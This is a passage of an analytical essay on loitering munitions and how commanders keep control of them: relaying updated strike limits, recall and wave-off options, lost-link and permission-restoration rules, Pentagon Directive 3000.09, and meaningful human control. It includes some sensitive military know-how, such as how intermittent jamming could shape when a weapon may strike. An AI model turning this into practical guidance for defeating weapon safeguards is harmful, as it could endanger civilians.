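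Munitions that have the update can pass it to the others. In the example, jamming cuts them off from the operator but not necessarily from one another, since neighbours may be only a few kilometres apart. Suppose eleven have the update at 08:00 and each repeats it once, with a 30 per cent chance of reaching the twelfth. The twelfth then has a 98 per cent chance of getting it.

Each relay should forward the original message with its original code, so that a faulty aircraft can't alter the order on the way. Relaying still helps the enemy locate each aircraft that transmits, and it spreads a mistaken order as efficiently as a correct one.

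It's unclear how many weapons in service could do this. The Turkish manufacturer STM says its Kargu-2 can fly in a swarm of up to 20, and Poland's WB Group claims that one operator can control ten of its Warmates at once. Bode and Watts, drawing on earlier research, caution that many advertised swarm functions are either remote-controlled or programmed in advance. They also worry that one person overseeing many weapons will have too little time to think about any of them. An operator controlling ten Warmates would also have ten acknowledgements to check.

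A partly delivered update can be more dangerous than none, because people act on it. At 08:05 a liaison officer might tell the convoy's leader that the road is safe. Families who had been hiding in a wood would then drive on while one munition was still searching for targets along the road. The commander should treat the road as open to attack until all twelve aircraft have confirmed the ban, which, on the figures above, will probably never happen.

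Mixed versions can also disrupt any plan that divides the work among the aircraft. Suppose the old bounds gave each aircraft its own strip of the box and the new ones redraw the strips. Until all twelve have switched, two may dive on the same tank while none covers the next strip. A common switching time, say five minutes after the last broadcast, would keep them synchronized but leave the convoy unprotected for five more minutes. The sensible compromise is for each aircraft to apply new bans on receipt but wait to apply new permissions until every aircraft has acknowledged them. An aircraft that has received nothing needs a separate rule for lost links.

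### Bringing an armed aircraft down

A recall command is easier to send than a new set of bounds because it is only a few characters long, but it is harder to carry out safely because an aircraft carrying a warhead has to come down somewhere.

| Form of recall | What the munition does | Main risk to people below |
|---|---|---|
| Return | Flies back and lands | It carries a warhead over everyone on the route, including the launch crew |
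| Divert | Flies to a chosen area and circles or comes down there | People may have moved into the area |
| Hold | Circles without striking | Little at first, but it still has to come down when the fuel runs out |
| Self-destruct | Detonates its warhead away from any target | Blast and falling fragments |
| Safe crash | Disarms the warhead and comes down | The impact itself, then an unexploded warhead on the ground |

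According to the encyclopedia entry *Loitering munition*, some loitering munitions can return to their operator if they have enough fuel, while others cannot be recovered and destroy themselves when a mission ends early.

The Center for the Study of the Drone describes wave-off as a way to "ditch the aircraft harmlessly", which ordinary rockets and mortar rounds can't do. How harmless this is depends a good deal on the aircraft's weight. A Switchblade 300 weighs 2.5 kilograms at launch, while a Harop weighs 135 kilograms. Even if the warhead didn't go off, an aircraft as heavy as a Harop falling at 100 metres a second would hit with roughly the energy of a family car at 110 km/h.

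The information used to choose a diversion area gets old, just as it does for the box. A field that was empty in the 22:00 photographs may be where the refugees stop to rest. The staff should choose the diversion area as carefully as they choose targets, and check it again when they check the rest of the bounds. If twelve munitions come down in one field, they also leave twelve wrecks that a farmer could find, some perhaps with live warheads.

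The commander has fewer options as the flight goes on. If the munitions have fuel until noon and need 40 minutes to fly home, they can return only if the order arrives by 11:20. After that he can still divert them somewhere nearer, but by 11:55 he can do little more than choose whether they explode or crash.

Cost may also affect whether anyone gives the order. The Center for the Study of the Drone put the price of a Switchblade at about $70,000 in 2017, and an operator who calls one off may lose it without hitting a target. A reader commenting on a blog post by Bode and Watts suggested that operators may avoid self-destruction because it looks like bad planning, and strike a doubtful target instead. The reader offered no evidence, but the incentive to avoid self-destruction is real enough, and it is weaker when the munition can return.

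### The last seconds

A wave-off comes during the final approach, when the munition is already diving, so the munition must be able to pull out and keep flying. The patent *Multimode unmanned aerial vehicle* describes an aircraft that can leave its homing mode and resume searching for targets. It has enough lift to carry its own weight and at least enough power for level flight.

A munition needs height to pull out of a dive. If it is diving at 60 degrees and 100 metres a second, and can curve upwards at about three times the acceleration of gravity, it drops roughly 170 metres before it flies level. It therefore has to begin pulling out about two seconds before it would otherwise hit. At half the speed, it needs a quarter of the height and half the time.

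The operator has to act earlier than that. If the video reaches him half a second late, he takes a second and a half to recognise a bus and press the button, and the signal takes another half second, the bus must come into view at least four and a half seconds before impact. General Clark said the train at the Grdelica bridge appeared less than a second before the bomb struck. If so, no abort of this kind would have worked. On the longer estimate, of somewhat under seven or eight seconds, an abort might have worked.

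Later in the dive, some munitions may still be able to steer into an empty field beside the target, or disarm the warhead and hit with their weight alone. Each option has its own deadline, and after the last one passes, no order can stop the strike. An update to the limits can also arrive too late. If the barred zone arrives one second before a munition hits a tank beside the road, the munition will still hit the tank.

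The link to the weapon is weakest during its final descent. Bode and Watts note that small munitions such as the Switchblade and the Kargu-2 rely on a line-of-sight connection to the ground station. As the aircraft drops towards its target, a hill or a row of houses may block the signal in the seconds when the operator most needs it.

All this depends on somebody watching. An autonomous munition doesn't need an operator to approve the dive, so it may make its final approach with nobody watching. A wave-off button gives the convoy very little protection unless the operator gets an alert when a dive begins.

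### What manufacturers claim

Most public information about these features is in Watts and Bode's catalogue of 24 weapon types. More than half of these types have an abort or wave-off function, according to their manufacturers or other public descriptions.

| Type | What manufacturers or press reports say it can do |
|---|---|
| SkyStriker | Abort up to two seconds before impact |
| Switchblade 600 | Abort at any time, then attack the same target or another |
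| Hero-120 | Go back to circling, attack again or fly to a recovery area |
| Rotem L | Fly back for a new battery and another mission |
| Orbiter 1K | Return and land if it doesn't find its target |
| Mini Harpy | Stop an attack at any stage, when an operator controls it |
| Harpy NG | Attack a second target or ditch in a set area if it can't find the first |
| Harpy, Chien Hsiang | Break off if the radar stops transmitting |

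These are claims about what the weapons can do, and the catalogue gives no figures for how often an abort succeeds. The SkyStriker's two-second figure is plausible given the arithmetic above, but the catalogue's quotation from the manufacturer, Elbit Systems, doesn't specify whether the time is counted from the operator's command or from the moment the aircraft receives it.

Some of the details are unreliable. Bode and Watts's report says that the Chien Hsiang has no electro-optical sensor, while their catalogue lists cameras among its equipment. Definitions can also overstate what these weapons can do. In the entry for *ground loitering munition* on Sõnaveeb, an Estonian dictionary site, the English text says that such a weapon can abandon an attack, but the Estonian text says only that it may have that ability.

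Sales material is especially weak evidence about abort functions, because customers and critics both like to hear that an operator can stop the weapon.

There is little evidence from actual use. Britain's Fire Shadow was supposed to let an operator divert it at the last moment if civilians appeared near the target. Its manufacturer, MBDA, reported that an operator selected and hit a target in a demonstration in May 2011, but that doesn't test the abort. The Ministry of Defence cancelled the programme at a loss of £95 million, without having deployed the weapon in war. For types that have seen combat, such as the Harop and the Switchblade 300, public accounts describe strikes rather than aborts. A successful abort leaves no damage to report and little reason to release the video, so the lack of examples doesn't show that aborts are rare or that they fail.

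Some buyers have treated in-flight human control as essential. The U.S. Army asked for a small munition that operators could wave off in mid-flight, according to the Center for the Study of the Drone. The U.S. Air Force dropped an autonomous loitering munition called LOCAAS in the early 2000s after deciding that the lack of human oversight was too risky.

After launching a Harpy without a data link, the crew can't recall it. Only the operators of the radar it is attacking can make it break off, by switching the radar off.

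The Mini Harpy's entry suggests that the abort function depends on the mode. The manufacturer promises control "up to the last moment" only when a human operator guides the weapon, so a commander who switches it to hunt radars by itself may not have the same control.

The Tactical Tomahawk was the first version of the Tomahawk cruise missile that could be retargeted by data link. Retargeting it is easier than changing the limits on the armour mission, because the crew redirects one missile from one known place to another, and a person has chosen both. Changing the conditions under which twelve aircraft may pick their own targets takes more than a new pair of coordinates. Bode and Watts mention that the Iranian-designed Shahed-136, which Russia uses against fixed targets in Ukraine, may also be able to receive new coordinates in flight, but this is analysts' inference.

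A link is also useless if nobody doubts the target. The Tomahawks that hit the school at Minab may well have been retargetable, but that could have helped only if someone had questioned the database entry, or the report about the commander, while the missiles were in the air.

### Which bounds were in force?

Suppose a munition hits a bus on the road at 08:20. If it had received the ban, investigators should look for a fault in its navigation or software. If it hadn't, they should ask why the staff took 27 minutes, and whether anyone told the convoy that the road was safe. They can't start either inquiry until they know which version of the limits the munition was using, and the munition was destroyed in the strike.

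Without such records, it can be hard to establish how a weapon was used, as a dispute over Libya shows. A United Nations panel reported in 2021 that forces allied to the Libyan government had used weapons such as the Kargu-2 the year before, and that these weapons could attack "without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition". The manufacturer, STM, replied that an operator carries out all the Kargu-2's missions, although it had earlier advertised an autonomous mode. The panel gave the matter one paragraph in a report of more than 500 pages, and no published log shows which mode the forces used.

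Each aircraft would need to record at least:

- a fingerprint of the bounds in force, with the times at which it received them and switched to them
- every later message, including those it rejected and why
- the time of its last contact with the operator
- its position, the time and the sensor reading that triggered the strike

The fingerprint is a short string calculated from the whole file, and in practice two different files never produce the same one. The aircraft therefore doesn't need to keep a readable copy of its orders after the strike, which matters if the enemy recovers the wreck. Headquarters would keep the complete file, the photographs behind it, the times they were taken and the names of the people who approved the bounds. Without these records, investigators could establish that an aircraft had version 3 but not that version 3 was based on photographs from the night before.

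All the clocks have to agree. If the aircraft's clock runs three minutes slow, a ban that took effect at 07:58 may seem to have taken effect at 07:55, before the crew sent it.

Most loitering munitions don't come back, so they have to send the record before impact. The munition could send a short message as it begins its dive, giving its number, the fingerprint, its position and the time. Jamming would stop that message from reaching the operator after 08:00, but nearby aircraft could store it and pass it on if one of them later returned or got a link. Acknowledgements at the ground station would be enough for perhaps nine of the twelve. For the others, the best evidence may be a memory chip in the wreckage, which investigators can recover only if whoever controls the road lets them reach it.

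## What should the weapon do when the link is lost, and when it returns?

When jamming cuts off the armour mission at 08:00, an average of 0.8 of the twelve munitions have not received the ban on strikes near the road. Unless a neighbour relays the ban, they will follow whatever lost-link rule was set before launch. If there is no such rule, they will probably keep searching for targets to strike, because they have no instruction to stop.

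### Five lost-link rules

A munition that loses its link can carry on until its fuel runs out, or only until its validity window closes. It can carry on in a smaller area or against fewer types of target. It can hold, which means circling without striking in case the link returns. Or it can abort at once, which means giving up its permission for good and then flying home, diverting or destroying itself.

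To compare these rules, suppose instead that no convoy has entered the box, a drone has just photographed it, and the staff confirm the bounds at 08:00, just as the link fails. The table uses the same invented rate as before, 0.002 relevant changes per square kilometre per hour. The last column, area multiplied by hours, measures how much searching the munition can still do.

| Rule from 08:00 | Chance of a new relevant change before it stops | Share of the remaining search it keeps |
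|---|---|---|
| Carry on until fuel ends at 12:00 | 55% | 100% |
| Carry on until the validity window closes at 08:15 | 5% | 6% |
| Shrink the area to 4 km² until 12:00 | 3% | 4% |
| Hold without striking | None while it can't strike | 0% |
| Abort at once | None | 0% |

Risk and searching fall together because both depend on area multiplied by time. A commander can cut the risk by more than the chance of finding a tank only if he knows where the tanks will go. If half of them have to cross a bridge inside the 4-square-kilometre box, the munition does 96 per cent less searching but loses only half its chance of finding a tank. The staff would have to choose that box before launch, since they can't send it afterwards.

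The small box also depends on the munition measuring its position accurately, and an enemy who jams messages may jam satellite navigation too. If the measured position could be wrong by 500 metres, a munition restricted to a box two kilometres square might strike anywhere in about nine square kilometres. The chance of a relevant change in that larger area by noon is 7 per cent, more than twice the figure in the table.

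Dropping target types would do little in the armour mission, where the munitions target only armour. It could help with a munition that also targeted trucks. If half of all relevant changes affected only trucks, dropping trucks as a target type would cut the 55 per cent risk to 33 per cent.

Holding keeps the munition available if the link comes back, but it uses fuel. In an article for the Modern War Institute at the United States Military Academy, the researcher Burak Oktenli combines holding with aborting. Before a high-stakes action, his system would wait a limited time for authorisation and abort if none arrived. In the armour mission, the munitions could hold until 11:20, when they would have just enough fuel to fly home, and then leave. He would also enforce this rule outside the AI software, so that an enemy couldn't obtain permission to strike by deceiving the software.

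Every rule in the table except the first is a form of default-to-abort rule, because the munition stops striking, at least in part, when a condition fails. In the actual mission, the validity-window rule would never have allowed the munitions to strike. The newest photographs were ten hours old at 08:00, so the chance that something relevant had changed was already 86 per cent, and a 15-minute window counted from the photographs had closed at 22:15 the night before.

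A rule that responds to losing contact never applies to a Harpy that has no data link, because the weapon is out of contact from launch. Its commander has to rely on limits that work without messages, such as area, time and fuel.

### How long a silence counts as lost

A munition can only infer a lost link from messages that don't arrive. Suppose the ground station sends a signal every minute, and each has the same 60 per cent chance of reaching a given aircraft as the broadcasts did before the jamming. If one missed signal counted as a lost link, an aircraft with a normal connection would stop searching for targets in four minutes out of ten.

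If the munition waits for five missed signals in a row, it will raise a false alarm about once every 2.7 hours, or more than four times an hour across all twelve aircraft. Waiting for ten almost eliminates false alarms. But if the link really has failed, the munition hunts for ten minutes with nobody able to stop it, with about a 3 per cent chance of a relevant change in the full box during that time. Sending the signal every five seconds would be better than either option, because ten missed signals would then take less than a minute.

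The dive needs a separate rule because small munitions may lose their line of sight to the ground station just before impact, and aborting on any loss would cancel many lawful strikes. A designer might let a munition finish a dive that it began with a working link. At the average rate, hardly anything changes in five seconds, but there are exceptions, such as the passenger train that reached the Grdelica bridge just before a missile hit.

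### What American policy requires

The most detailed public rules on this come from the United States. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), usually called Directive 3000.09, required a weapon to complete its engagements in a timeframe consistent with the commander's and operator's intentions. If it couldn't, it had to end the engagement or seek more input from a human operator before continuing.

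The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) replaced that text with stricter wording. It added geographic area and other environmental and operational constraints to the time limit, and changed "seek" to "obtain". Under the old wording, somebody could perhaps have argued that a munition complied if it sent a request and carried on when no answer came. The new wording rules out that argument, so a jammed munition that can't stay within its limits has to terminate the engagement.

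But neither version requires a weapon to stop merely because it has lost its link. The duty applies when the weapon can't complete an engagement within the limits its commander intended. If the commander in the armour mission intended the munitions to hunt across the whole box until noon, a munition that does so with a dead radio is still within those limits. The directive therefore makes whatever limits the commander wrote sound legally binding, but doesn't require him to write anything about lost links.

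The 2023 definition of failure supports the same conclusion. It lists jamming and degraded communications among the causes of failure, and calls for developers to reduce unintended engagements to acceptable levels while meeting the mission's objectives. It also specifies that this doesn't mean "never engaging targets", which a developer could cite to argue against a munition that aborts whenever its signal weakens.

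The 2012 directive had a sentence on lost communications, but it applied only to semi-autonomous weapons, which attack targets that an operator has selected. If such a weapon was part of an uncrewed platform, its designers had to ensure it would not start choosing its own targets when communications failed. This rule would clearly have covered an uncrewed aircraft carrying operator-guided missiles, but it would not have covered the twelve munitions, because they choose their own targets from the start.

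That sentence does not appear in the 2023 version, but its removal may have changed little. The newer text still defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one intended to attack only what an operator has selected, so a weapon designed to pick its own targets after losing contact would count as autonomous in that mode. It would usually need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Those officials would have to verify that the weapon ends the engagement or obtains operator input when it can't keep within its limits, although the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for urgent military need.

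Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who led the revision, told reporters that it was "not a major policy change", according to Inside Defense. That supports the milder reading, but the Pentagon dropped a plain prohibition, which is easier for an engineer to apply than a definition and a committee.

### The update ordered in June 2026

The 2023 text may be out of date. On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which told the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, says the Pentagon must then review the directive every year to keep up with AI.

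The 90 days ended on 3 September. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline. It is therefore also unclear whether the duty to terminate or obtain operator input survives, and whether the sentence on lost communications has been restored. The apparent lack of news coverage is only weak evidence that no update exists, because the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April without announcing it, according to Bloomberg reporting in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. That doctrine suggests the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets by itself.

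Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and former Marine, objected to the speed of the Pentagon's rewrite of its autonomous weapons policy. In a letter of 12 June, described in DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, he credited the existing directive with ensuring that weapons have geographical limits and "allow for termination". He warned that weaker safeguards could lead to strikes on friendly troops and civilians, and that foreign adversaries might deliberately trigger such incidents.

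According to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement*, the memorandum calls for contract clauses to ensure that no company or adversary can disable a military AI system or prevent its use. This bears on lost links, perhaps unintentionally, because an adversary with a jammer can disable a munition that stops when it loses contact. The passage seems to be aimed mainly at suppliers that might restrict their own products, and the memorandum also calls for controllable AI. Still, an official drafting a new directive could cite the memorandum to support either a strict default-to-abort rule or a permissive one.

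### Can an enemy buy safety with a jammer?

If the munitions stop whenever they lose contact, the enemy can protect his tanks by jamming the link. Under the 15-minute rule, jamming that starts at 08:00 disarms all twelve munitions by 08:15, which protects the column as well as shooting them all down would. The road is then safe until noon, long enough for the column to travel 75 kilometres at 20 km/h.

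*Inducing and Mitigating a Self-Reinforcing Degradation in Decision-making Teams* (2016) describes the same weakness in organisations. It compares command by permission, where a subordinate asks for approval and waits for it, with command by negation, where the subordinate acts at the right time unless a superior refuses. When overloaded superiors discard messages, subordinates who need permission become passive and miss chances to block threats. The paper therefore recommends command by negation.

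That advice works poorly for a jammed munition. Under command by negation, the munition carries on unless somebody objects, but a jammer that blocks approvals also blocks objections. Nobody could then call off the 08:20 strike near the road, even if every officer at headquarters knew about the convoy.

In a second article for the Modern War Institute, Oktenli replies that leaving permissions unchanged doesn't defeat jamming either, because the weapon still has less information than before. He proposes that planners decide in advance which actions remain available when conditions get worse. A munition might lose permission to strike but keep permission to navigate, watch, follow a target, move, relay data or return to a set area. Some kinds of target might remain open to attack if several independent onboard sensors agreed, while others would require fresh confirmation from outside.

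This reduces the military disadvantage of default-to-abort but doesn't remove it, because following a tank doesn't stop it. The munition's pictures could still help the commander if he can receive them. Suppose it has to fly 20 kilometres at 120 km/h to escape the jamming. It could photograph the box, leave, send the pictures and return in 20 minutes, plus however long the staff take to study them. That is too slow for the full box, because the 15-minute window would close before the munition got back. For a 25-square-kilometre box, the same tolerated risk allows 62 minutes, so there would be time to decide and strike.

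Jamming also puts the enemy at risk, because a jammer that transmits for hours gives away its position, and the attacker may have artillery or another weapon that can hit it. Oktenli notes that intermittent interference can be cheaper and harder to locate, so it is the more attractive tactic when a brief interruption is enough.

A carry-on rule gives the enemy a different opportunity. An enemy who knows that munitions keep hunting without contact could drive tanks past a village, start jamming, and film the attacker's munitions killing civilians. Gallego has a similar worry about incidents that adversaries trigger deliberately, although neither he nor Oktenli cites a case.

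The objection therefore shows that stopping can do serious harm, but not that continuing is acceptable. How strong it is depends on the weapon. A system defending a base from incoming rockets may have seconds to act and little chance of hitting a bus, so a rule that disarmed it under jamming could get everyone on the base killed. The munitions in the armour mission search inhabited country for hours, and their commander can usually attack the tanks later by other means. If he can't, because the tanks are about to overrun friendly troops, he has a good reason to authorise strikes without a link in the small area where those troops are, but not across all 100 square kilometres.

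### Libya and Ukraine

Little firm evidence exists about how often weapons have struck without a link. The best-known case is the United Nations panel's 2021 report on Libya, which led to the dispute over the Kargu-2. The panel said the weapons were programmed to attack without needing a data connection, and called this "a true 'fire, forget and find' capability". This describes what the weapons could do, but the panel did not identify a particular strike that one of them carried out alone.

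The sentence before it is even more ambiguous. In it, the panel reports that uncrewed combat aircraft "or" autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2 hunted down retreating forces and supply convoys and "remotely engaged" them. The "or" leaves unclear which of them attacked, and "remotely" would be an odd word for an attack with no operator. The wording doesn't establish whether a Kargu-2 chose targets among those convoys by itself. If one did, it was attacking supply vehicles, whose status is harder to judge than a tank's.

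Heavy jamming in Ukraine has given both armies a reason to build drones that can finish an attack without a radio signal. The most common method is last-mile targeting. An operator finds a vehicle and marks it on his screen, and the drone's software keeps steering towards it if the video cuts out. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) treats this separately from weapons that are autonomous throughout an attack, and argues that criticism of one kind of system doesn't always apply to another.

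With last-mile targeting, a person has already chosen the vehicle, and the drone is out of contact for perhaps a few seconds. The ICRC would not call the drone an autonomous weapon if it only locks on to that vehicle, and even the 2012 directive's sentence on lost communications would have allowed it to continue. A bus can still pull alongside the vehicle after the link is lost, but the drone does not spend hours searching for other targets.

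In June 2025, Ukraine's military intelligence agency said that a Russian drone, the V2U, could search for and select targets by itself. The agency had good reason to examine captured drones carefully, but also to publicise a frightening Russian weapon. Wreckage can show that the software was able to search alone, but it seldom shows whether an operator was still connected when the drone attacked. Footage that turns to static before impact doesn't show whether the operator or the software chose the target. Wood and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy forces outsiders to make educated guesses about some military systems.

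Both armies also control some of their drones through a thin fibre-optic cable that trails back to the operator, so radio jamming can't affect the link. This works for a drone that flies a few kilometres to a target and explodes. It would suit the armour mission badly, because twelve aircraft circling over the same box for six hours would soon tangle their cables.

### Cutting permission at once and restoring it slowly

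Jamming often comes and goes, so a munition that stops when it loses contact also needs a rule for starting again. Oktenli's second article is mainly about this. He imagines a loitering munition that loses its data link and reliable satellite navigation while smoke and decoys confuse its sensors. It correctly gives up permission to strike. Then one thing improves. For example, it gets a clean position reading, or a target track stays steady for a few seconds. If the software treats recovery as the reverse of failure, the munition may regain full permission at once, although most of what it lost is still missing.

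His rule is to "contract immediately, but recover deliberately". Any failure of a mandatory condition should immediately cut permission. Restoring it should require sustained good evidence, confirmation from an independent source, new operator input, or some combination of these.

Without such a rule, a munition can switch repeatedly between having permission and not having it, which Oktenli calls permission flapping. Engineers prevent similar problems with hysteresis, which means using different thresholds for switching on and off. A thermostat that turned the heating on below 20 degrees and off above 20 would switch constantly, so it might turn the heating on at 19 and off at 21.

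Suppose a munition loses permission to strike after missing the once-a-minute signal five times in a row. It regains permission either after receiving one signal or only after receiving three in a row. The table shows the share of time it has permission under each rule, ignoring any other limits.

| Chance that each signal arrives | Restored after one signal | Restored after three in a row |
|---|---|---|
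| 60% (normal link) | 99% | 95% |
| 20% (partial jamming) | 67% | 6% |

Under partial jamming, a munition using the quick rule has permission two-thirds of the time and regains it about four times an hour. With the slow rule, it regains permission less than once every two and a half hours. The slow rule has little downside when the link is normal, so it distinguishes a working link from a bad one much better than the quick rule does.

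An enemy who understands the slow rule could still exploit it. He controls the jammer, so he can let three signals through at a time he chooses, perhaps when civilians are on the road or his own decoys are in place. Oktenli warns that intermittent jamming could let an enemy shape when a weapon has permission to act. Counting signals can't prevent this, but requiring an operator's message with a security code and a time can, because the enemy can block or delay such a message but can't forge one.

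For robots that work near people, *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) similarly recommends resuming only after the problem is resolved and someone has renewed the robot's authority. It also recommends limiting repeated attempts at automatic recovery. For a munition, such a limit might mean that after three interruptions it keeps holding until it returns to base. The paper also points out that an immediate stop can be unsafe, for example when a robot is supporting a person. A munition that stops searching for targets can also remain dangerous, because it still carries its warhead.

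Oktenli expects a short-range defensive system facing a mass attack to need a different recovery rule from a loitering munition near civilians, so he does not propose one set of thresholds for all weapons. That is sensible, but it leaves whoever buys the weapon to set the difficult thresholds. He makes a good case that restoration needs a rule, but his article is an opinion piece without test data and gives no evidence of how well a particular rule would work.

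### Why a restored link doesn't renew the bounds

Suppose the jamming stops at 09:00 and the munition can again receive messages over an excellent link. Nobody has looked at the ground since the staff confirmed the bounds at 08:00, so the information is as old as it would have been if the jamming had continued. At the assumed rate, there is an 18 per cent chance that something relevant has changed in the full box during that hour.

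What has changed is that somebody can now do something about it. The order of events matters, because the messages the munition missed may be the most important ones of the morning. If a ceasefire began at 09:00, a munition that resumed hunting as soon as it reconnected could break it within a minute. A safer sequence would be:

1. The munition keeps holding and reports its position, its fuel and the version of the bounds it has.
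2. It receives every restriction that it missed, including the ban on the road and any general order to stop.
3. The staff study new pictures, which may include the munition's own, and change the bounds if necessary.
4. An authorised person sends a renewal with a new expiry time.

The new expiry time should count from when the pictures were taken, not from when the link returned.

Permission to strike a particular target needs more care. Before the link failed, an operator may have approved a strike on a tank that the munition was tracking. When contact returns at 09:00, the tracker may still show a vehicle in roughly the same place, but smoke could have hidden the tank while another vehicle took its place. Oktenli would tie each permission to the evidence behind it, so that the permission lapses if the sensor image, navigation, target track, software version or orders change before the strike.

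This would be unworkable if taken literally, because a camera produces a new image many times a second. A designer would have to define which changes matter. The weapon might be allowed to continue after losing track of a target behind a tree for two seconds, but it would have to start again after losing it in a village for two minutes.

A commander may object that this delay wastes the best moment to strike, when the jamming has just stopped and the tanks are exposed. He can shorten it by keeping a reconnaissance drone near the box, preparing a renewal while the link is down, and sending it as soon as contact returns. The munition can then resume within a minute or two, because a person has just checked the area.

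### What testers would measure

A test that counts only hits and misses could overlook most of these faults, because a munition may wrongly regain permission twenty times and strike nobody if no target is nearby. Oktenli therefore wants testers to plot the permission state throughout an electronic attack and compare it with what the designers said should happen.

For the armour mission, testers could load the bounds into the munition's computer and feed it simulated signals, with no warhead involved. They would need to try at least these cases:

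| Test | Correct result | Fault it would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the link completely | Permission ends at the time the rule specifies | Late or missing cut-off |
| Let single signals through at intervals | Permission stays off | Flapping |
| Restore the link after the bounds have expired | The munition holds until a person renews them | Reconnection treated as renewal |
| Send "resume" before an older "hold" | The newer order takes effect | Messages applied in order of arrival |
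| Change the target track or software version after approval | Approval lapses | Old evidence behind a new strike |
| Restore navigation but leave the cameras confused | Only actions that don't need the cameras return | One good reading restores everything |

Testers should vary the timing of the interference from run to run. A jammer that pulses every ten seconds may expose a fault that one pulsing every minute does not, and a human tester trying to trigger an early restoration may find a fault that neither jammer would expose. Testers should also interfere with several munitions at once, because an update that reaches only some of them can leave them with different permissions.

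If a munition completes 300 independent test runs without wrongly restoring permission, testers can be 95 per cent confident that its true failure rate is below about 1 per cent. But if twelve munitions each have a 1 per cent chance of failure, the chance that at least one fails is 11 per cent. Showing with the same confidence that the whole group's figure is below 1 per cent would take about 3,600 clean runs. A computer can simulate that many in a reasonable time, but the simulation covers only the kinds of interference that somebody thought to include.

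American policy already provides some of the framework. Under both versions of Directive 3000.09, testers must examine new or revised operating states, and may have to retest the whole system if the way a weapon moves between states changes. Oktenli adds that a newer Pentagon manual calls for tests under electronic attack and in degraded conditions. In his view, the framework still lacks an explicit requirement to record the permission state over time.

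A manufacturer could therefore face another round of full testing if it changed the restoration rule after fielding, for example by requiring two good signals instead of three because users complained about delays. Retesting would be slow and expensive, but on the partial-jamming figures above, this small change would raise the share of time the weapon has permission from 6 to 25 per cent.

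## How much human judgment do old bounds still carry?

A munition could pass all these tests and still kill people its commander would have spared, because the tests check only whether it stays within its permission. Bounds written at 04:00 can authorise a strike at 11:00 that nobody would choose by then. Apart from the risk of error, there is the objection that old bounds may contain less human judgment than fresh ones, even though a person wrote them.

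### The argument

Several writings on human control supply parts of the argument, which runs in four steps:

1. The commander can't judge each strike as it happens, so the bounds stand in for his judgment.
2. He made that judgment about particular facts. In the armour mission, he believed that the roads were empty and that the tanks were about to assault a town.
3. The facts change while the munition is in the air.
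4. The munition still applies the words of the bounds, but to a situation the commander never judged.

The argument is part of a wider debate about "meaningful human control" over weapons. *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, a paper from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), credits the term to Article 36, a British non-profit that promotes public scrutiny of weapons. The term has spread partly because it is vague, which lets governments agree that control must be meaningful without agreeing on what that requires.

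In *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing first written for treaty talks in April 2016, Roff and Moyes (2021) try to spell out what meaningful human control requires. They say, among other things, that a person must start using the technology while the information about its surroundings "is still relevant", and that something must be able to intervene in time. They set no time limit, and "timely" could mean anything from picoseconds to days, depending on the technology and the harm it might do. They also leave open how far a person may be from an act, in time or distance, and still control it.

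*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint report by SIPRI and the ICRC, describes the problem as distance "in time, space and understanding" between the decision to use force and its effects. One ethical approach it discusses requires the person who decides to be able to give reasons that others can challenge. If a munition hits a bus at 08:20 and somebody asks the commander why, his reasons will be based on the road being empty when he made the decision.

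In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a more exact condition, usually called tracking. A system is under meaningful human control only if its behaviour responds to the human reasons that matter in the situation. Devitt (2021), in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, explains that they drew on work on free will, according to which people are responsible for actions they can reason through and change on ethical grounds.

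A munition that can't recognise a bus fails this condition on the road, because it would dive on the tank whether or not the bus was there. A Harpy partly meets it, because it responds when a radar goes silent, which is one reason to hold back. Meeting the condition therefore doesn't depend directly on the age of the bounds. A munition with hour-old bounds may track more of its commander's reasons than one with fresh bounds and worse sensors.

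### The case for deciding in advance

The second step of the argument is the weakest, because people can judge kinds of situations as well as particular ones. A parent who tells a babysitter to call an ambulance if the child stops breathing has decided what to do about an event that may never happen.

Robert Work, the American deputy secretary of defense from 2014 to 2017, takes a broad view of such decisions in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), published by the Washington think tank CNAS. He argues that a weapon's choice of target reflects enough human judgment if it belongs to a sequence "tied directly to a deliberate human decision" to carry out a lawful attack. Further supervision is then optional unless circumstances call for it. But he also wants the person who authorises the weapon to have enough information about the surroundings,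 including whether civilians are present. This makes his principles less permissive than his standard sounds, because a commander with ten-hour-old photographs of an inhabited area might not meet that requirement.

*Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes a military "advance control directive" that would record what an autonomous system may do while nobody can reach it. Its model is the advance care directive, which patients have used since the 1970s to refuse treatments such as tube feeding if they later can't speak for themselves. Commanders would prepare the military version with lawyers, engineers and other specialists, using simulations that speed up slow missions and slow down fast ones so that people can follow each decision. The directive would include the commander's goals, the risks the commander accepts and who is responsible for what.

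This could answer the argument directly. Suppose the commander in the armour mission had written, after several simulated mornings, that the munitions must stop striking within 500 metres of any column of unarmoured vehicles. When the convoy arrived at 07:30, the munitions would be in a situation he had judged in advance.

Devitt acknowledges that many medical studies have failed to link advance directives to outcomes that matter, because conditions near the end of life change quickly and few conversations are deep enough to cover what may happen. She thinks planners may do better with machines, because they can restrict a machine to a small set of functions. But she also notes that the machine can't reconsider the agreement, which is a limitation even though it makes the machine predictable.

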